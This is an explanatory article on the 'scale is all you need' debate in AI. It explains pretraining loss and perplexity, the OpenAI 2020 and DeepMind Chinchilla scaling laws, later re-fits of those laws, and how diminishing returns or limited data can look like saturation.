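# "Scale is all you need": whether scaling one AI architecture keeps paying off or saturates

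## What the position claims, and what saturation would mean

"Scale is all you need" is a slogan in artificial intelligence research for the view that existing kinds of neural network would reach general intelligence if developers made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power, leaving the method roughly unchanged. Researchers have no settled definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but most mean a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Critics expect the returns from scaling to run out, at least within any one network design, and some think a particular ingredient is missing. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics, described the phrase as the motto of a movement and added that T-shirts with the idea were still on sale.

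In much of this debate, people are talking about different things. The slogan covers three claims that could be true or false independently, and people use "saturation" for at least five different conditions.

### Tokens, training and loss

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017 in which an operation called attention lets each position in the text draw on the positions before it. The transformer is an architecture, meaning the fixed design of a network apart from its size, data and training method. A network's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, had 175 billion. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations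 used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scaling means increasing parameters, data or compute while keeping the basic method the same.

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, starts with random parameters, as Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model assigns a probability to each token of a real text, using only the tokens before it. The training program computes a penalty that is larger when those probabilities are lower, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the same text more probable. A vast number of repetitions produces a base model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful, honest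 assistant among the things this stage teaches.

The penalty in pretraining is the loss. It is easy to compute by hand for a short sentence. Take "The dog chased the ball", assume that each word is one token, and suppose that a model which has read "The" gives these (invented) probabilities to the words that actually follow:

| Next token | Probability | Surprise (negative natural log) | Surprise in bits (negative log, base 2) |
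| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| chased | 1/32 | 3.47 | 5 |
| the | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| ball | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.08 | 3 |

The loss on this sentence, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is 2.08, or 3 bits per token. Perplexity is 2 to the power of 3, or 8, which means that on average the model does as well as if it were picking at random among eight equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "ball" a probability of 1/2 would lower the loss to 1.91. For a real model, researchers run the same calculation over a large body of text that the model has not seen in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the same calculation and stresses that the loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

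Someone who had this model could store the last four words of the sentence in about 12 bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, starts from that equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of the varied methods of modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data.

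Loss is an awkward measure for comparing models, partly because it depends on how text is split into tokens. If another program split "ball" into two tokens, the same 12 bits would be spread over five tokens and the loss would be 2.4 bits instead of 3, with no change in the quality of prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about comparisons between model families in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* also gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

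So researchers measure abilities separately, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only over a limited range of ability, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so that models from different years can be compared on one scale. Models with similar loss can have different index scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but index scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index Ivanov used, estimates that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference is equivalent to about sixteen months of progress.

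### Where the slogan came from

The usual starting point is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computation have beaten methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. In 1997 a program using deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-made edge detectors. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress with it then levelled off.

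Sutton names two very broad families of methods that scale, search and learning, and his essay does not recommend any particular network. The history it recounts is partly one of designs replacing each other. In speech recognition, for example, the statistical models that won later lost ground to deep learning. Someone who takes the bitter lesson seriously could consistently expect the transformer to lose ground to a newer design too.

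*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, came closer to the slogan. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but otherwise much the same kind of system. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Even so, Branwen called GPT-3's architecture obsolete and described GPT as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI.

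On 14 May 2022, Nando de Freitas of Google's DeepMind wrote on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" DeepMind had just presented Gato, one network that handled hundreds of tasks. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints the whole thread, which also lists what scaling was supposed to include: models that are bigger, safer and faster, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data". De Freitas also asked for more research on S4, a way of processing long sequences without a transformer. In a reply quoted by The Next Web, Marcus granted that de Freitas knew larger models alone would not be enough.

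None of these three texts, then, defends the slogan that scale is all you need. Evidence that size alone falls short refutes a claim they mostly do not make. But a defender who counts new memory designs and new kinds of data as "scaling" is in a worse position, because hardly any result could refute that view. The dispute can make progress only once these claims are separated.

### Three claims under one slogan

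The most modest is a claim about prediction: scaling lowers a model's prediction error, and does so by a predictable amount. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, two philosophers, call this the weak scaling hypothesis. In their formulation loss follows a power law in compute, that is, a formula of the form *y = axᵏ*, where *a* and *k* are constants and *k* is negative. Multiplying compute by ten then always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. They cite early measurements across vision, language and audio with *k* between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.07, ten times the compute takes 15 per cent off the loss; at −0.35 it takes off 55 per cent. (The formulas that researchers later fitted to language models are more elaborate.)

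The prediction claim will hold in future only if the regularity continues beyond the range where anyone has checked it, developers find the data and the chips, and the architecture can learn the patterns that remain in the text. Researchers can test the claim, because it would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it "falsifiable yet uninteresting", since hardly anyone would care about prediction error if it had no connection with what models can do.

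The claim about abilities is that lower error brings broad new competence. Branwen's argument for it, which the essay calls the pretraining thesis, traces what a model has to learn to keep getting better at predicting text. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and how often spaces occur, lowers that to about 5. Learning spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it to slightly under 3. At around 2 bits, the output begins to form sentences. After that, the gains per character become tiny while the knowledge they require becomes harder to learn. A model that always picks the right pronoun for Janelle, instead of choosing "he" or "she" at random, improves its average by less than 0.02 bits. People reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen attributes the gap between models and people to failures in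 understanding causality, common sense and other people's intentions, such as predicting that ice cream melts in a freezer.

The thesis may well be right and still be useless, as Branwen saw, because plenty of methods would achieve intelligence in theory, given a computer bigger than the universe. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in steps to find where it is weakest. The argument holds that loss will keep falling with more compute and data, without new ideas, perhaps all the way to the true noise in the text. It then holds that a model that had caught every pattern in the text would have a large share of all human capabilities, and that abilities arrive fast enough along the way to matter. nost accepted all of this except the last step. The projections are important if ten times more compute makes a model noticeably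 smarter, but not if that takes a hundred successive tenfold increases. In the worst case, most of what people mean by intelligence depends on the final reductions in loss, which are too small for any test set of practical size to detect.

The sufficiency claim, which the slogan "scale is all you need" expresses, is that this process leads to general intelligence without a new architecture. For that to be true, everything above must hold for every ability that general intelligence involves, including abilities that written text seldom displays, and all of them must emerge with the data and compute that people can supply. Branwen listed ways the claim could fail. There might not be enough text, for instance, or abstraction might need a different architecture, so that current models would level off at poor performance. He then more or less dismissed these worries because GPT-3 had worked. That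 seems too quick, because GPT-3 showed that some unplanned abilities were achievable on an affordable budget, and the sufficiency claim covers all the abilities that general intelligence involves.

Reinforcement learning produced the jump in capability from GPT-4o to o3 at roughly constant loss. This is evidence against the view that pretraining alone is enough, but not against the claim that scaling one architecture is enough, because reinforcement learning changes the training and can leave the architecture as it was.

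Authors use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the prediction claim the weak hypothesis and a version of the claim about abilities the strong one. Branwen's strong hypothesis is closer to the sufficiency claim. Branwen's "weak scaling hypothesis", which the essay attributes to DeepMind as of 2020, is that researchers will have to invent the right algorithms module by module, roughly following the mammalian brain, and that each module will then scale.

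### The missing forecast

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's main objection is to the strong version, on which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. If unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, no result can count against it, because an ability that fails to appear at one size could still appear at a larger one. They would want proponents to say in advance which abilities will emerge, and when.

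They add that some of the sudden jumps may come from the choice of score, and cite 2023 work by Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic in the GPT models. As a made-up example, suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with size, from 50 to 70 to 90 to 99 per cent. Its chance of getting all five digits of an answer right then rises from 3 to 17 to 59 to 95 per cent. Marking only complete answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though the number of wrong digits falls gradually. Tests made for people may also not measure the same thing in a language model. A model's high score on a human IQ test, for example, need not reflect whatever the test measures in humans.

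The other side has largely conceded that these forecasts are missing. In the essay, Branwen used a scaling formula to project that about a thousand times GPT-3's compute would take the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, then wrote "I don't know" in answer to the question of what a model at that level could do. As far as Branwen could tell, nobody else knew either. When OpenAI published a chart of its successive models' loss in November 2026, the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

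The claim about abilities may still be testable. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and fitted a formula that predicts each one's index score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. New models could contradict its prediction that lowering the loss by a given amount raises the index by about a given amount. This is a weaker claim than the one enthusiasts care about, since it names no particular ability. Release date also matters, because the index still rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss. The sample is also small and spans only eighteen months. Still, the philosophers' objection seems to apply much more strongly to forecasts of specific abilities than to forecasts of the average.

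### Five things that people call saturation

Strictly, a model family saturates on a measure when more scaling of the same kind brings almost no gain on it. People often leave out the measure, and then "saturation" can mean any of several things.

Loss may be close to its floor. Text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training will let a model predict which of two friends a stranger's letter will mention first. The loss that remains after a model has learned every pattern is the irreducible loss. Nobody knows how large it is, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the difficulties that Pachocki himself admits. Experiments with human guessers give only an upper bound, because a better predictor could achieve a lower loss. Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate for English, which Branwen quotes, was 0.6 to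 1.3 bits per character.

A network might also level off well above the floor of the text because the remaining patterns are too hard for it. nost raised this possibility and saw little evidence for or against it. This is the case that matters for a dispute about a single architecture, but a flat curve alone cannot establish it. Stronger evidence would be a different architecture that keeps improving on the same data with the same compute.

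Scaling could also saturate in a separate way, with loss still falling but models gaining no new abilities. nost suspected this of GPT-3. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 working from a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. These scores could mean either that prompting hid most of what GPT-3 could do or that the extra size had added very little. nost predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That prediction now looks wrong, given the advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity that Lorica reports alongside the fall in loss. It is harder to say how much lower loss contributed to those advances, because reinforcement learning grew over the same years.

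Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores reach the maximum. If the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on three questions, a model that scores 97 may be barely good enough to get that score or far more capable, so the score doesn't show that the model has reached its limits. Benchmarks can also miss progress long before scores reach the maximum. Branwen complained in 2020 that the standard language benchmarks barely reflected what was new about GPT-3.

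Some people say "saturation" when they mean that further gains cost more than they are worth. Rising cost is more accurately called diminishing returns, because each gain is more expensive than the last but gains continue. Whether they are worth the money depends on prices and on what the gains are useful for, and opinions on that can change fast. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that people first scoffed at GPT-3 as a waste because it was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but scored only moderately better. Two years later, few people in the field saw it that way.

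### How a power law comes to look like a plateau

A power law appears to level off when plotted on ordinary axes, so diminishing returns are easy to mistake for a ceiling. Suppose the loss starts at 4 and every tenfold increase in compute reduces it by a fifth. Loss then equals 4 times compute to the power of −0.097, with compute measured in multiples of the starting amount.

| Compute | Loss | Drop from the row above | Place on a chart one metre wide | Logarithm of the loss (base 10) |
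| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.00 | | 0.1 mm | 0.602 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 1 mm | 0.505 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 1 cm | 0.408 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 0.51 | 10 cm | 0.311 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 0.41 | 100 cm | 0.214 |

With compute evenly spaced along the bottom axis, the points for the first three rows crowd into the left-hand centimetre. The curve plunges there, then falls by only 0.41 over the last 90 centimetres. Most people would call that a plateau. On logarithmic axes, every multiplication by ten has the same width and every drop of a fifth has the same height. The last column falls by 0.097 at each step, so the points lie on a straight line. Both charts show the same process. It is just as easy to overestimate progress from a logarithmic chart, because a steady line can hide the fact that each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling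 & the Log-x Chart* describes people who became excited about OpenAI's reasoning models because they misread charts of this kind.

A floor bends the line on logarithmic axes, but the bend may take a long time to show. If 1.5 of an initial loss of 4 is irreducible, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by a fifth, the losses are 4.00, 3.50, 3.10, 2.78 and 2.52. A power law with no floor, falling by about 11 per cent at each step, stays within 3 per cent of those figures over the whole range. Only precise measurements would separate the two curves, even though the power law eventually approaches zero and the other curve approaches 1.5.

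Charts that plot loss against date, as OpenAI's do, are even harder to interpret because they don't show compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who saw the chart in January 2026 could reasonably have called it a plateau, but could not have told from it whether the method was reaching its limits or OpenAI was putting its effort elsewhere. Raschka takes the figures as proof that pretraining has not levelled off, but would still like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP.

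## The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Most forecasts of how much more compute will improve models go back to two sets of experiments, one at OpenAI in 2020 and one at DeepMind in 2022. Both found that loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, but they disagreed about how fast each should grow. For about two years, developers followed the 2020 advice, which turned out to be wrong.

### What OpenAI measured

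Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The researchers left out embedding parameters when they counted a model's size, because the trends came out cleaner that way. (Embeddings are the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers.) Where only one resource was in short supply, a simple power law in that resource fitted the loss:

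| Scarce resource | Loss | Effect of ten times more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16 per cent lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20 per cent lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11 per cent lower |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compute law assumes the best model size for each compute budget. The compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude and the size trend six, but the data trend covered only a little over two. None of the three bent at the upper end, although Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that all must flatten eventually.

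Each law holds only while the other resources are plentiful. A model that keeps growing on a fixed dataset stops improving and begins to overfit, learning accidental patterns in its training text that don't carry over to new text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that to avoid this, the data must grow about fivefold whenever the model grows eightfold. The network's proportions mattered much less than its size. A wide transformer with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. But an older architecture, the LSTM, fell behind the transformer on tokens late in a passage.

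"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) included advice on how to spend a fixed compute budget. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, two per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text. Large models learned so much more from each token that it seemed best to build a very large one and stop early, with its loss still about 10 per cent above where it would have settled. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It estimated that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

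"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also noted that its scaling laws could not all hold forever. Because the amount of training data grows slowly as compute increases, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that much text. The paper estimated that the two laws conflict at roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a loss of about 1.7, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. In an early forecast of saturation, it conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best possible performance at that point.

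### Chinchilla

By 2022 developers had built much larger models without using much more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

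"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with training compute, C. The first was to train models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and find which run had reached the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50. The second was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't make good use of the additional text and larger ones saw too little text. These minima gave an exponent of 0.49. The third was to fit a formula to all the final losses, which gave 0.46. OpenAI's 2020 figure had been 0.73. An exponent near 0.5 means that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times the compute, both should be about ten times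 as large.

The estimates put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind therefore trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another benchmark, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also needs about a quarter as much compute to run.

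The two models also differed in ways other than size and amount of data. Chinchilla used a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, and its training text, four times as large, was more likely to include some of the test material. A smaller comparison better isolates the effect of size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each and the same ratio of depth to width. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size OpenAI's law recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

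This result also removes most of the reason to expect the collision OpenAI predicted. If data grow as C^0.5, OpenAI's exponents imply that the data law falls as C^−0.048, almost as fast as the compute law at C^−0.050, so the two lines take far longer to meet. The predicted ceiling seems to have come largely from training models on too little text.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference from OpenAI's results to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually shrink it towards the end of training, which lowers the final loss. OpenAI had used the same schedule for all its models, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. The DeepMind team thought this had distorted the comparison between short and long training. They added that most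 of OpenAI's models were very small, and that the trend in the best model size curves slightly as models grow.

Later work supports the second point more than the first. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. By their formula, embeddings are about 80 per cent of a model that has a million other parameters, half of one with ten million, and under 5 per cent of one with a billion. In small models, the parameters that OpenAI counted therefore grow much faster than the total, so the best size appears to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's results over OpenAI's range of sizes and counted parameters as OpenAI did, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters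 and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's law on two datasets and then corrected it step by step. They attribute its disagreement with DeepMind's law to leaving out the computation in the last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, to too long a warm-up at the start of training, and to optimizer settings that did not suit every model size. After these corrections, their results agreed closely with DeepMind's. The two accounts overlap, since both include the omission of parts of the network that depend on vocabulary. In both, the learning-rate schedule matters little, so DeepMind's near-equal split has held up better than its explanation of why OpenAI got a different answer.

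### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted became the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training a model with N parameters on D tokens, each seen once. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss added because even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters cannot represent every pattern in language. B/D^β is the loss added by training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss.

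The paper's appendix gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Multiplying the parameters by ten therefore divides the size term by 10^0.34, or 2.19, and multiplying the tokens by ten divides the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.91. The table starts from Chinchilla's parameter and token counts and multiplies both by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute. The last two columns use constants from a 2024 re-fit instead.

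| | 2022 constants: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 2022 constants: 700 billion, 14 trillion | Re-fit: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | Re-fit: 700 billion, 14 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible loss (rounded after adding) | 0.247 | 0.124 | 0.157 | 0.069 |
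| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

With the 2022 constants, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, from about 0.25 to about 0.12, but lowers the total loss by only 6 per cent. Both figures are fair descriptions of the improvement, but Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor may be the more meaningful measure, since small reductions in it could reflect large improvements in quality. Using that measure requires knowing where the floor is.

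### The 2024 re-fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's raw results, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss from the point's colour. After dropping five outliers, they fitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

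Two mistakes account for most of the difference. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault made the results look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs.

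The correction also resolves a contradiction in the original paper. At the best split, making the model 1 per cent larger and the dataset 1 per cent smaller should leave the loss unchanged, so α times the size term must equal β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that it was trained on far too little data. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. With the re-fit, both products are about 0.028, so the formula agrees with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built.

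Twenty training tokens per parameter became a widely used rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Many later developers deliberately used far more tokens per parameter, since a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

With either set of constants, a bad split can look like saturation. MT-NLG, a model from the same period, had 530 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Gopher, and trained on 270 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is only 0.003 below Gopher's with the 2022 constants and 0.005 below with the re-fit, though the constants apply only loosely because the models used different text. Someone comparing the two could easily have concluded that scaling had stopped working. Chinchilla used the same architecture as Gopher and roughly the same compute, but its predicted loss is lower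 by 0.057 with the 2022 constants and 0.026 with the re-fit.

### Why a power law at all

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws and could not say when to trust them. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the general shape of their formula from standard learning theory, which treats the error caused by a model's limited size separately from the error caused by training on a finite sample. For simple cases, that theory suggests exponents of about one half. The measured exponents are lower, so the theory explains why the formula has separate terms better than it explains why improvement is so slow.

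According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the leading hypothesis is that the scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the data. One version, the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, supposes that language contains a huge number of separate patterns, a few common and most of them rare, and that a network learns the common ones first. Later patterns are no harder to learn, but they come up less often. If the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to 1/k^1.3, then after a model has learned the n most common patterns, the total frequency of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3. Learning ten times as many patterns therefore roughly halves the total frequency of those not yet learned, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

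A related idea treats examples as points in a space with one dimension for each relevant feature of the data. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a plane and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. If error is proportional to that distance, the exponent is one divided by the number of dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues mention this as a very rough interpretation, and their data exponent of 0.095 would correspond to ten or eleven dimensions.

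*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu, offers another explanation, based on the network's internal structure. A language model has to represent many more features than its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. The features therefore overlap and interfere, which adds an error proportional to one over the width. Layers reduce error mainly by averaging, and the part of the loss that depends on depth shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. The number of parameters grows roughly as width squared times depth, so a network whose width and depth grow at the same rate has to become about eight times larger to halve these errors. That corresponds to an exponent of one third, close to DeepMind's 0.34.

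These theories differ in what they imply about relying on a single architecture. If progress is slow because the remaining patterns are rare, a new architecture would probably face the same diminishing returns. If it is slow because features interfere with one another, a design that stored them differently might improve faster. Both kinds of theory can roughly reproduce the observed exponents, so fitting the curves does not show which is correct.

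### How little the fit says about the floor

Nobody has observed E. Researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve to infinite model size and infinite data, and the estimate changes with their method. With the 2022 constants in the table above, a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.81. The re-fit, which uses the same experiments, puts E at 1.82, so no model of any size could reach 1.81. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted a more flexible formula to DeepMind's results and estimated E at 1.46, with a 95 per cent range from 0.42 to 1.88. A claim that models are close to the irreducible loss needs much better evidence than these fits.

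A close fit does not establish the shape of the curve either. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with a variant in which model size and data interact, as they did in one of OpenAI's 2020 formulas. On a large set of training runs, the standard formula accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in loss and the variant for 99.8 per cent. But when both are used to predict the loss of larger models than those in the fit, the variant's error is about a third of the standard formula's.

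The constants are also specific to one body of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web collection and on computer code. The best split of compute between model size and data hardly changed, with exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. This suggests that the advice holds for other data, but not that E keeps the same value. Better text can also change the advice. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. The old formula cannot predict how much improving the data mixture will shift the curve.

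### When unique text runs out

The standard formula assumes that every token is new. DeepMind estimated that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Developers who lack that much good text can train on what they have several times, with each pass called an epoch.

A few epochs cost very little. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that, for the same compute, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as fresh text. To describe what happens after that, they replaced D with a quantity of "effective data":

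effective data = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* is 15, a round figure for illustration, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, forty are worth about 15, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16. This is saturation in a strict sense, caused by the limited amount of unique text.

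In this formula, repeating data can become useless but never harmful. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that repetition does become harmful, and sooner for larger models. They use the standard formula, count repeated tokens as new, and add a penalty. In its simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra epochs, N is the size of the model, and U is the amount of unique text.

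They then trained models with the settings each formula predicts to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The standard formula's settings, 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, gave a perplexity of 20.4. The effective-data formula's settings, 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, gave 19.3. The penalty formula's settings, 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 epochs, gave 17.7. Strong weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, cut the penalty coefficient by about 70 per cent, so how soon a model stops gaining from repeated text depends partly on the training method.

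Bryant and Liu build overfitting into the formula and add a ceiling on the loss:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

D now means unique tokens only, and T is the total number seen, including repeats. The first term of h accounts for a model that is too small, the second for too little training, and the third for overfitting, which rises with model size and falls with more unique data. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is the natural logarithm of 32,000, or 10.37. The fraction h/(1 + h) stays between 0 and 1, so the loss lies between E and L₀, whereas in the standard formula the loss grows without limit as data shrink to zero. The new formula reduces to the standard one when h is small, overfitting is negligible, and each token appears once.

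Most importantly, a fixed stock of text now has a best model size, even with unlimited compute. The table shows this size, calculated from DeepMind's 2022 constants and Bryant and Liu's illustrative overfitting constants (c = 2,000, γ = 0.5, δ = 1). Nobody has measured the overfitting constants at this scale, so the pattern matters more than the numbers.

| Unique tokens | Best model size with unlimited training | Lowest possible loss |
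| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 6 billion parameters | 2.01 |
| 100 billion | 90 billion parameters | 1.82 |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion parameters | 1.74 |

E is 1.69 in every row. A developer with 100 billion tokens would see the loss level off at 1.82 and then rise as the model grew, and could easily mistake this plateau for the limit of the architecture or of language itself. Ten times as much text would lower the plateau without any change to the network.

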